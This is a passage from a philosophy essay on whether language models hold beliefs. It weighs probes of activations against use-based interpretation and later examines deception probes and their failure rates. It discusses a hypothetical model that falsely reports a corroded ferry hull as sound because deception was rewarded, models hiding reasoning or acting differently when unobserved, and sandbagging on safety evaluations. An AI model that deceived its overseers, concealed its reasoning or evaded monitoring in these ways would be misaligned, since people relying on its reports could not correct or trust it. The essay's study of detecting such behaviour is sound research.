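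Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) provide some of the data in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, which tests a proposed indicator of consciousness. They define a belief by its role, as a representation that guides the model's response, "not necessarily what the model holds to be true". To measure how dominant a belief is, they insert activations from the model's reasoning into a separate run of the same model, with a prompt that makes it describe what was inserted. They then count how often the answer in question, such as "Paris", appears in the description.

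The questions had well-known answers, and most of the prompts also contained a false claim, for example that the capital of France is New York. The table gives the median dominance of the correct answer minus that of the false one, so a negative number means that the false answer dominated:

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
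| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Both models shifted further towards the false answer when it came from the better source, as a belief should. But changing the instruction shifted them more than changing the source did (0.48 compared with 0.18 in Gemma, and 0.14 compared with 0.07 in Llama). An instruction to defer to the user is a reason to go along with the claim that New York is the capital of France, but it is hardly evidence for that claim. The states that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured therefore behave at least partly like acceptances. Amplifying one of these states produced the corresponding answer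 in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, so the states do guide answers, but acceptances would also do that.

This supports Friedman and Duede's objection but also suggests a way to answer it. Researchers could apply the same probe while varying the evidence for a statement and keeping the stakes fixed, then while varying the stakes and keeping the evidence fixed. A state that changed only when the evidence changed would be a better candidate for belief. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should study behaviour across many contexts, but researchers could also use probes in those contexts.

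The interpretation would still not be automatic. Some philosophers, including Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, think a person's beliefs are fragmented, so different situations bring out different ones. A man may remember his old telephone number only when he has a keypad in front of him. If models are like this, a state could vary between contexts and still be a belief. Researchers would have to ask whether it varied because of what was at stake or because the context made different information available.

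### Faults of one probe and limits of all probes

Researchers can correct several of these faults by including negated statements in the training data, along with equal numbers of conflicting and aligned pairs. They can also test steering directions by steering the model with them. If a probe for correctness did no better than chance after these changes, that would be some evidence that the model had no direction for correctness on the task. A follower of Davidson cannot use the existing failures as support for holism, because they could also have occurred if every belief had its own state that researchers had not yet found.

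The objection from holism applies even to a probe without any of these faults. Suppose researchers copied the activation for "The ferry is in dock" into a network with no states about boats, harbours or departures. The probe would give the same score, because the score depends only on the activation. But the network would not believe anything about a ferry. So a probe's score is never enough to make an activation a belief.

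A probe's score can still be a reliable sign of a belief if the state it measures has the connections a belief needs. A bank clerk can tell from one line of a ledger that a customer is in debt, although being in debt depends on contracts, laws and payments that the line does not contain. Researchers who use a probe on the same model they trained it on are in a similar position, provided they have first established that the state has those connections.

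Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that if a belief's identity depends on all its connections to other beliefs, two people can hardly ever share a belief, and nobody can keep one for long, since learning anything new changes some of the connections. In a language model, each new token might then replace every belief with a slightly different one. An interpreter who talked to the model would have as much trouble finding the same belief twice as a researcher using a probe, so this extreme form of holism gives no reason to prefer the interpreter.

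A moderate holist says that only some links matter, or that beliefs count as the same if their links are similar enough. For the belief about the ferry, the links that matter might include those to being a boat and being able to leave. Researchers could test for such links by editing the state and checking whether the model also changed its answers about whether passengers can board and whether the berth is free. If the right answers changed, moderate holism would give no reason to deny that the state was the belief's vehicle in that model.

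Most of the evidence in such a test would be what the model says and does in different circumstances. An interpreter might collect much of the same evidence, and ascribe the same belief, without looking inside the model.

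## Ascribing beliefs from use alone

An interpreter who never looks inside a model needs an account of belief that doesn't refer to internal representations. If meaning is use, what a system believes depends on what it says and does across many circumstances. Interpretationists ask which beliefs would best explain this behaviour, while inferentialists ask what the system's statements commit it to.

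### Predictions and commitments

Interpretationism is the view that to have a belief is to be well interpreted as having it. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) trace the view to Davidson and Daniel Dennett and apply it to language models. On their version, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers many circumstances and is easy to use. An apple's "desire" to fall explains nothing, because we can't tell when the apple has this desire except by watching it fall. A woman's desire for coffee does explain her behaviour, because it lets us predict that she will go to the café, stop after a few cups and perhaps want more tomorrow.

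Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then says that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The weights and the training text explain these answers in principle, but it is far easier to predict them by supposing that the model believes what it was told. We can ascribe beliefs to the model even if it invents some details. If it makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can still predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers on every subject were wildly inconsistent, it would have no beliefs at all. Interpretationists disagree about how much a believer must be able to do. Dennett was willing to ascribe simple beliefs to a thermostat, whereas Davidson reserved belief for creatures that have a language and understand what it is to be mistaken.

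Robert Brandom's inferentialism starts from the obligations speakers take on when they assert something. Someone who asserts that the ferry is in dock is committed to its not being at sea, and must give reasons if challenged. Other speakers keep track of what she is committed to and what she is entitled to say. The content of her claim is its role in this practice of giving and asking for reasons: what would justify it, what follows from it and what it rules out. The inferences need not be formally valid. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) gives the example of someone who has twenty dollars and concludes that she can buy a twenty-dollar paperback. Brandom counts this as a good inference if speakers accept it, even without an extra premise about a bookshop.

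The two theories differ when people are inconsistent. Suppose a resident of the harbour town says that the ferry is in dock and then bets that it is at sea. An interpretationist may conclude that he does not believe what he said, while an inferentialist will say that he is still committed to it and owes an explanation.

Arai and Tsugawa think inferentialism suits language models, which learn to infer "this is a fruit" from "this is an apple" without anyone programming a rule of logic. They also call the models anti-representationalist, arguing that if developers replaced "apples are red" with "apples are rainbow-coloured" throughout the training text, the model would adopt the new claim. This shows that the model depends on what people tell it, as does a child who learns about kangaroos from books. Rorty's argument was about all speakers, including those who can see, so a model's lack of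 senses does not support it.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Whether beliefs help to predict what a model does is an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested it on nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

- **Medicine.** Given a patient's profile from a US health survey, does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
- **Werewolf.** Given part of the transcript of a game in which players try to identify the werewolves among them, is a certain player a werewolf?
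- **Social science.** Given the description of an experiment, will condition A produce a higher average result than condition B?

For each case, the researchers used 16 prompts. Three asked for the probability of a "yes", one as a number, one on a five-point scale, and one as a choice among five ranges. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 set a probability threshold for the decision, using four thresholds and three equivalent wordings of each. For the 20% threshold, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another said that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. A third offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Someone who puts the probability at *p* expects to gain 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1 points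 from this bet, so it is worth taking only if *p* is above 20%.

The hypothesis was that a single number for each case, *z*, lies behind all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder interpret *z*, which is between 0 and 1, as the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. For each decision *j*, they assume that

logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)) and β*ⱼ* > 0.

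For a given prompt, α and β are fixed, and only *z* differs between patients. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes a "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) = −α/β. For the prompt that asks for a number, *z* is the average of the probabilities that the model would report.

Suppose that for the bet above, β = 2 and α = 2.77, which puts the threshold at *z* = 0.2. For a patient with *z* = 0.3, logit(*z*) is about −0.85, the right-hand side is about 1.08, and the model takes the bet about three times in four. For a patient with *z* = 0.1, it takes the bet about one time in six.

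Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases and tested the formula on others. For each new case, they worked out *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then worked out *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For the strongest models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Scores generally rose with a model's overall ability, and weaker models scored much lower. Using two numbers per case, or more flexible curves, did not improve the predictions.

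For the strongest models, the predictions also remained accurate when the researchers fitted a common formula to two of the wordings or domains and applied it to the third. This bears on the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes, which Friedman and Duede thought probes could not detect. The prompts changed the stakes but not the evidence about the patient, and a single number still predicted the decisions, as it should if the number measures belief. In weaker models, the threshold depended on the wording, and they often required a higher probability to take a bet than to make the equivalent decision. People who dislike risk do this too, so it doesn't show that the weaker models have no beliefs.

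Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, so some of the coherence may come from the model estimating a probability in its written reasoning and then applying the stated rule. This does not have to be a problem for an interpretationist, because the theory requires only that the answers fit together, however the system produces them.

### What the number does not settle

Smolin and Wilder calculated *z* from the models' answers, without examining any activations. Any system that gave the same answers would get the same *z*, however it produced them. *z* is therefore like weight in Davidson's comparison, a number used to keep track of what something does, not an object inside it. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief also requires a particular kind of inner state.

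We also cannot learn from the number what the belief is about. The researchers take it to concern kidney disease because the prompts do. To confirm this, an interpreter would want answers to other questions, such as whether the patient's kidneys filter blood normally or what a laboratory test would show. The experiment measures how strongly a model holds a belief once someone has settled what the belief is.

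It is also unclear what holds the belief. It could be the trained model, which takes part in a vast number of conversations, or an instance, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. Smolin and Wilder compared these in two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning, without asking it to settle on a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Instances of one model can therefore hold different degrees of belief about the same case.

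In another test, the researchers predicted an instance's answers from those of a second instance that had reasoned differently about the same case. This generally worked better than guessing but less well than using the first instance's own answers. The beliefs therefore seem to belong partly to the model and partly to the instance.

### A second speaker and a shared world

Davidson would not have ascribed beliefs to a model from its answers to prompts alone. In his later work, he argued that a speaker's words have content only if the speaker has responded to a shared world together with someone else, which he called triangulation. Verheggen (2017) explains in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* that the argument starts from the premise that the content of our most basic utterances depends on what typically causes them. But every utterance has many causes. When a child says "ferry", the causes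 include the ship, the light from it and the stimulation of her retinas.

Davidson thought that a second creature helps to identify the relevant cause. When two lionesses hunt a gazelle and react to each other's movements, the gazelle is the common cause of what they do. But this doesn't determine which aspect of the common cause matters. A ferry, for example, is also white, large and moving. A solitary creature can't settle which of these it is responding to, because whatever seems the same to it will count as the same. Two speakers can disagree and discover that one of them was wrong. If a child says "ferry" when a coal barge docks and her mother corrects her, they are settling what the word applies to. Once they have settled that, whether a particular ship is a ferry isn't up to either of them.

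Verheggen thinks we don't need a second creature to identify the ship as the cause, since we can describe even a solitary animal as responding to things around it. The question is harder for a language model, because only text reaches it, and the ferry is further back in the causal chain, behind the people who wrote about it. Still, when a user and a model discuss a paragraph, they share it and can correct each other. If the model accepts photographs, they can disagree about whether the ship in a picture is the ferry or the barge. Davidson required only that speakers' history lead back to such exchanges "directly or indirectly", so they need not have triangulated on everything they talk about. It is unclear whether training on a record of other people's exchanges is an indirect link of the right kind.

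Davidson's emphasis on history led him to conclude that an exact physical replica of a person could lack thoughts entirely, which many philosophers find hard to accept. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), he imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it does not recognize the friends, because it has never met them, and that it means nothing by "house", because it did not learn the word.

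A network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained language model would be a closer parallel to Swampman than an ordinary copy of that model. The copy is not a Swampman, because its weights come from the trained original. Smolin and Wilder's method would give the randomly initialized network the same *z* as the trained model for each patient. Lederman and Mahowald's definition would also give it the same beliefs as the trained model, whereas Davidson would say that it has none.

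Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, makes a related objection to the view that only models trained on human feedback can refer to things. On this view, a model already so good that the training left its weights unchanged would still gain the ability to refer. This is odd but not absurd, since a perfect forgery differs from a real banknote only in its history and yet isn't money. But an interpretationist ascribes beliefs mainly to predict behaviour, and the accidental network's history makes no difference to those predictions.

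### Words without intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's words have no meaning for an interpreter to find. Their first premise is that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if their producer has suitable intentions, and their second is that language models cannot have such intentions. To support the first, they imagine that Sita says a bat is stuck in the window, thinking it is an animal, when everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Intuitively, what she said is false, so by "bat" she meant the animal, even though her listeners understood her differently. Her intention may be implicit, in that her concept of the animal causes her to say "bat" without her thinking about what the word means.

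Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that when a model writes "bat", nothing determines which kind of bat it means. Readers give the word a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, as they might with a trail an ant left in the sand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn a great deal by relying on it.

An interpretationist can accept the first premise and reject the second. Sita's intention is clear from what else she would do, such as calling an animal rescue service rather than the cricket club. Similarly, a model that has said bats can fly will say, if asked, that many of them eat insects, not that they are made of willow. Lederman and Mahowald describe a harder case for anyone who denies that models have intentions. They asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them.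 It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited that reference from the training text. On a standard theory, only someone with an intention can introduce a name.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise partly by saying that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means. This is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. Later layers revise it to fit the context, and Arai and Tsugawa note that "bank" has different vectors in passages about rivers and about finance. If one of these revised vectors makes a model both write "bat" and mention wings, the model has much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require for an implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that people could interpret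 the vectors in many ways, but Verheggen makes the same point about mental pictures and anything else inside a speaker. If use can settle what Sita's concept is about, it might also settle what the vector is about.

Another of Lederman and Mahowald's arguments is harder to answer. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on our texts. A model's weights alone therefore cannot determine what its words mean. An interpretationist should accept this and say that the meaning also depends on the community whose language the model learned. But then two identical networks could have different beliefs, which is closer to Davidson's verdict on Swampman than Lederman and Mahowald's definition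 suggests.

### Owing reasons

Inferentialists have a further difficulty, because they think that to make a claim is to take on an obligation, and it is unclear whether a model can do this. Arai and Tsugawa look for the answer in fine-tuning. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model learns by minimizing

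−ln sigmoid(*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where *r*₁ is its score for the preferred answer and *r*₂ its score for the other. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Arai and Tsugawa treat a low rating as a sanction, like a rebuke for breaking a rule, and conclude that these exchanges with people establish what it is correct for the model to say.

But the formula records only which answer people preferred, not whether they were right to prefer it. Brandom himself insisted on the difference between what people do and what they ought to do. If the raters all think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then "Sydney" is not a mistake under a theory that equates correctness with their verdict. The raters can avoid this problem by treating an atlas as the standard, as the grain merchants did with their balance. This makes the model's answers correct or incorrect, but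 it does not make the model a participant in the practice, since people also call a faulty balance wrong without expecting it to give reasons.

A participant would have to keep some of the score itself. Suppose a model says that the ferry leaves at noon and later that the harbour is closed until two. A user could point out the conflict and see whether the model withdraws one claim or reconciles the two. The user could also object to a correct claim without giving a reason and see whether the model stands by it. If it gave way every time, it would be responding to disapproval and not to reasons. Even a model that passed such tests might conform to norms without being bound by them. But the same doubt can arise about a person, and it is hard to see what an inferentialist could look for besides more of the same behaviour. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models are rational in the sense Brandom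 requires.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's objection applies to any theory that ascribes mental states based on behaviour alone. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), he imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, yet it only looks things up. It could not exist in practice, because if a judge could choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the programmers would have to provide for 10⁹⁰ sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block needed only to show that sensible behaviour does not guarantee intelligence.

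Lederman and Mahowald discuss a simpler case, the early chatbot ELIZA. Someone who talks to ELIZA for an hour might conclude that it has beliefs, but the hypothesis that ELIZA is a lookup table is better because it predicts the chatbot's mistakes. This reply does not work for Block's machine, which makes no such mistakes during the hour. Its table is also too large for anyone to use to make predictions, so by Lederman and Mahowald's standards, ascribing beliefs to the machine would be the best available explanation.

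An interpretationist could accept that the machine has beliefs, since no one will ever encounter it. A better answer is that the programmers' beliefs explain its replies, which are sensible because someone thought about each conversation beforehand. But this answer depends on where the replies came from, so it doesn't rely on use alone.

Actual language models differ from Block's machine. Søgaard points out that most of them can memorize only a small fraction of their training text, so they must have some other way of predicting it. Othello-GPT also made legal moves after an opening that researchers had left out of its training data. Still, the objection shows that a purely behavioural test can't establish whether the answers have a common source. Block's programmers could have written all 16 answers about a patient separately and made sure they agreed. Smolin and Wilder's method would then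 find a suitable *z*, although nothing in the machine would connect the answers. We expect a single belief to affect many actions, which suggests adding the condition that some common process must produce the answers. Researchers can test that by looking inside the system.

### Logging a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to look inside models for beliefs, goals and other attitudes to propositions. Finding features for concepts is not enough, because the features for "killing" and "humans" might be active whether a model's goal was to kill humans or to avoid killing them.

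Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would list a model's most important attitudes as they occur. For a model playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Current methods are far from this. Ordinary probes test only for propositions chosen in advance, and sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts. Researchers have edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises tourists to go there. But when the edited model completes "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. A log entry saying the model believes the tower is in Rome would therefore be only partly right.

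Chalmers compares this project with earlier ones. Davidson's radical interpreter starts from behaviour. David Lewis replied in 1974 with an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, desires and means. The interpreter of an AI model can be in nearly the same position, with access to the model's weights, activations and training history. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start instead from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands questions, and deny that mechanistic interpretability can help us discover a model's mental states.

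Davidson's principles do not support such a strict ban. He held that meaning is public, in the sense that a suitably equipped observer could discover all of it. A model's activations are also public to anyone who has its weights. On his view, they cannot constitute the meaning of the model's words, because people understand the words without seeing the activations. But they can still be evidence of what the model would say or do in untested circumstances.

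An interpreter could use this evidence by following Smolin and Wilder's suggestion that studying a model's behaviour can tell researchers what to look for inside it. Researchers could work out *z* for several hundred patients from the model's answers, then train a probe to predict *z* from the model's activations as it processes each profile. This probe would learn from the model's own pattern of answers, unlike truth probes, which learn from labels that reflect what researchers think is true. If it also predicted *z* for new patients, the researchers could edit the activations and see whether all 16 answers changed together. If they did, the answers would have a common cause, unlike those of Block's machine.

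This would extend Davidson's method, because interpretation comes first and gives the activations their significance. The requirement of a common cause concerns how a model produces its answers, and researchers can state it without saying that the cause represents anything. Rorty could accept it as well, since he rejected representation but not causation.

The interpreter would return to representations if she used activations to settle what a model believes when no possible behaviour could settle it. Suppose two models would give the same answers to every prompt and had the same history of exchanges with people, but had different activations. Lewis could say that their beliefs differ, but Davidson could not. Chalmers notes that use-based accounts often leave content indeterminate, and he favours combining use with the information that a state carries. Davidson thought that when use supports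 two interpretations equally well, there is nothing further to find out.

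## When a probe and the model's own words disagree

Davidson's view that there is nothing to find out beyond what use supports looks hardest to accept when a model might be lying. A lie detector is useful only if there is a fact about what the model believes that its words do not settle. But if a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it, then a model that lies without ever slipping up seems not to be lying.

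### Two reports on one hull

Suppose a ferry company uses language models to read maintenance logs and report whether its ships are fit to sail. One log has several months of hull thickness readings that together show dangerous corrosion. Two models read the log, and both report that the hull is sound. The sincere model missed the pattern, while the insincere model detected it but calls the hull sound because its training rewarded reports that kept ferries in service. The two have given the same answers to every question so far. Someone who doubts that models have beliefs can use the less loaded terms Chalmers suggests and ask whether the report came from the system's model of the hull or from its goals.

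An interpretationist can also consider what each model would do in other circumstances. If the company decided to scrap the ship and asked for reasons, the insincere model could cite the readings that show corrosion. The log would be the same and only the company's interests would have changed, so a new answer would suggest that the model had not believed its old one. Researchers would have to check which readings it cited, because a model that ignored the log and said whatever suited the company would also change its answer.

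Models that write out their reasoning give an interpreter more to work with. If the insincere model wrote that the readings looked bad but the company needed the ship, an interpreter could recognize the insincerity without a probe. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models left some of their reasoning unwritten, and the reasoning they did write looked innocuous. An interpreter therefore has to treat written reasoning as more speech, which may be as insincere as the report.

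The insincere model might also change its answer only when it had good evidence that nobody was checking. Researchers can run thousands of copies of a model in staged situations, but a capable model may recognize the staging. If it would still answer differently in a real case, that is a fact about how it uses words, even if no interpreter has observed it. A use-based account can tell the two models apart only if it counts what they would do as well as what they have been observed doing.

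The models also differ in what causes their reports. If researchers blocked the process that makes the insincere model favour the company, it would report corrosion, but the same intervention would not change the sincere model's report. Rorty accepted inner causes, so he could recognize this difference too. But an edited model is not quite the original, so its new report is indirect evidence of what the original believed, much like a confession made under the influence of a drug.

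### Learning from instructions to deceive

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a probe that they hoped would detect such differences without any staging. Natarajan and colleagues, who reused the method, describe it in four steps:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, and insert it into the model's reply instead of letting the model write its own.
2. Do this twice, once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
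3. Record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five, so that the probe cannot tell whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict which instruction the model received.

A common measure of such a probe is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, with guessing giving 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on new kinds of deception. Their tests included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations.

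In the training data, the label "deceptive" records only which instruction the model received. The researchers supplied the replies, and both instructions ask the model to pretend, so no reply is a lie that the model chose to tell. A probe trained this way could still pick out concealed insider trading, which is impressive, but later tests suggest that such success depends heavily on the setting.

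Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model from Google, and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. They also wrote 23 other pairs of instructions, most of them about a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The table compares the original instructions with whichever of the 23 pairs worked best on each test:

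| Test | AUC with original instructions | AUC with best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Lying when told to, in a persuasion game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when questioned | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The scores in the last column are optimistic because the researchers chose the best pair for each test after seeing the results. A single probe they chose beforehand averaged 0.721. Probes trained on examples from the test itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten tests, so the activations did contain something that separated honest from deceptive responses. But whatever separated them in one test often separated them poorly in another.

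The researchers trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the choice of facts accounted for only 2.5%. In the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the wording accounted for 71%. They conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive. The results fit equally well with a more cautious description, that each probe detects whatever difference its two instructions produce inside the model.

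False alarms support the cautious description. Natarajan and colleagues report that, in earlier research, such probes flagged fiction and role-play, and sometimes completely honest responses. Another study found that related classifiers mostly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. If the ferry company asked a model to write a script for an emergency drill, the probe might flag a line saying that the hull had split, even though nobody was deceiving anyone.

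### Labels that come from interpretation

The test on known facts comes from MASK, a benchmark that uses a different standard of deception. For each proposition, one prompt gives the model a reason to lie and another tries to elicit what it believes. If the model tells a neutral questioner that a hull is corroded but writes, as the company's press officer, that the hull is sound, the second statement counts as a lie. This is a sensible way to interpret a speaker, but it evaluates what the model says in one context by what it says in another. If a model lied in both contexts, the benchmark would count it as honest and would record a false alarm if a probe flagged it.

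The probe's score of 0.374 on this test is below chance, so honest answers tended to get higher scores for deception than lies did. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows why a truth probe can do worse than guessing even if the model hasn't learned to hide what it knows. If researchers train a truth probe on yes-or-no questions about hulls, in situations where the model is supposed to answer correctly, the true answer is always the prescribed one, and the probe may learn to detect the prescribed answer. In a situation that calls for lying, the prescribed answer is always false, so that probe will identify the false answer as the true one.

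The study's probes averaged an AUC of 0.376 across four models on subjects outside their training data. A probe that followed the prescribed answer would score below chance whether or not the model still carried information about the truth. This is the same kind of confusion as mistaking answer mass for correctness, and it matters especially for models like the insincere one, which learned to deceive because deception was rewarded. Researchers who took the low score at face value would conclude that the model no longer registered the corrosion, when their probe had been tracking the prescribed answer.

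*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The labels, such as "falsification", came from judgements of the agents' behaviour. The probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. But when the researchers set its threshold so that it flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. A combined detector, which also covered concealment and equivocation, caught 35.9% at the 2% setting. If a monitor with a 2% false alarm rate checked each turn separately and its false alarms were independent, an honest agent would set off at least one alarm in about 64% of 50-turn runs.

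The agents in this test were versions of Google's Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of what Gemini had done. GLM had no access to Gemini's internal states, so whatever the probe detected was a response to evidence in the transcripts. The probe worked as an interpreter of another model's behaviour, and its high AUC shows that an interpreter can recognize much of what the judges counted as falsification from the transcripts alone.

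A probe can correct some of the interpretations it learned from. Suppose a judge mislabels one transcript in twenty out of haste. These mistakes follow no pattern, so the probe mostly learns what the correct labels have in common, and when it disagrees with the judge, a second look will often show that the probe is right. But if the judge always mistakes a confident tone for honesty, the probe will learn to detect the tone. To discover that mistake, researchers would need examples of confident lies and hesitant truths, identified without relying on the judge's labels or the probe.

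### The man who disagreed with his brain scan

Rorty thought about how an instrument could gain this kind of authority long before he attacked representation. In *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965), he defended the idea that scientists might one day discover that sensations are brain processes. Kurt Baier had objected that people are the final authority on their own pains. Baier thought physiologists might use an encephalograph, which records brain activity, to show that someone was lying about a pain, but never that he was mistaken, because such a mistake was inconceivable.

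Rorty asked Baier to imagine a time when scientists have found the same brain process in everyone who reports pain, and doctors relieve pain only by acting on the brain. A man, Jones, is burned. He winces, and the encephalograph records that process, but he thinks he feels no pain. He is not lying, because he is watching the instrument and wondering whether he has made a mistake. If people tell him that "pain" includes what one feels when burned, he may answer that he does feel something, but it is quite different from what he feels when someone sticks a pin in him.

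Rorty argued that nothing in Jones's experience could settle whether he has an unusual sensation or doesn't know how to use the word "pain". People could adopt a public test for knowing how to use the word, but then anyone who failed it would lose his authority about his own pains, however sincere he was. Without such a test, they could never rule out that Jones misunderstood the word. Baier's claim that nobody can be mistaken about a pain therefore applies only to people who know what pain is, and other people decide who meets that condition.

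Rorty also described how the instrument might come to set the standard. In his example, parents give children portable encephalographs that murmur "pain" whenever the right brain process occurs. At first, the right process is the one that accompanies sincere reports by people who learned the word in the old way. Later, it is whichever one the machines respond to. People can then tell a sincere speaker that his training has failed and that he doesn't yet understand what pain is. Rorty wrote that "inability to be mistaken does not entail inability to be over-ridden."

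Rorty made this the basis of a theory of mind in his 1970 paper *Incorrigibility as the Mark of the Mental*. He called a belief incorrigible if there is no accepted procedure that would make it rational to believe the opposite, as Tortoreto (2024) explains in *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility*. An incorrigible belief may still be false, but people have no agreed way of showing that it is. Brandom stresses in *Vocabularies of Pragmatism* that this makes incorrigibility a social status. If people allowed "cerebroscopes", instruments that read the brain, to overrule sincere reports, they would no longer have minds in Descartes's sense, though they would still have beliefs and desires.

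Rorty gave only thoughts and sensations this full protection. Reports of beliefs, desires and intentions are only nearly incorrigible, because the person's later behaviour can override them, as when the harbour resident bet against his own statement about the ferry. So even for people, Rorty allowed others to contradict the kind of report a lie detector is supposed to check.

### Who should overrule the model

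Baier accepted that an instrument could expose a liar, and denied only that it could correct a sincere speaker. His view therefore allows for a probe that exposes a lying model. Rorty's harder case would arise if a model said, with every sign of sincerity, that it believes the hull is sound, while its other behaviour showed that it had registered the corrosion. Researchers would then have to ask, as people ask about Jones, whether the model is wrong about its own belief or uses "believe" in some other way. Training has taught the model to produce such sentences, but may not have taught it to produce them when they are true.

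Current deception probes have a much weaker record than the encephalograph in Rorty's thought experiment. His instrument agreed with the reports of every subject before Jones, but the same probe may detect one kind of lie almost perfectly and do worse than chance on another. Rorty's instrument was also based on reports from competent, sincere speakers. Researchers have no similar set of model reports they already know to be sincere, so they tell a model to pretend to be honest instead. Rorty's doctors could remove pain by changing the process the instrument measured, but directions that work well in a truth probe are often poor at changing a model's behavior.

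A probe could build a track record in cases that researchers can settle in some other way. Suppose a probe classifies a model as lying in 200 cases in which the model says it is sincere. In each case, the researchers run copies of the model in situations that remove the reason to lie, and the copies change their answer in 170 of the cases. The researchers do the same in 200 cases that the probe classifies as honest, and the answer changes in 10. They would then have good reason to trust the probe over the model in the next case of the same kind, before running any test. They would also have reason to trust it when no test was possible, as long as the situation was similar enough to the ones they had checked.

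The record could also count against the probe. Rorty wrote that one man like Jones would do little to threaten an established theory of pain, but that many such men would threaten it seriously. If the probe repeatedly flagged models and their behavior never confirmed the result, the researchers should conclude that it was detecting something else, as researchers who built truth probes had to conclude from their results on negated statements.

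The ferry company saves money whenever a model reports that a hull is sound, so it matters who judges the record. Suppose the company adopts a rule that nothing may override a model's report of its own beliefs. By Rorty's definition, such reports would then be incorrigible within the company, but they could still be false. The company would have lost its means of detecting dishonest reports, and passengers and insurers could reasonably refuse to accept the rule.

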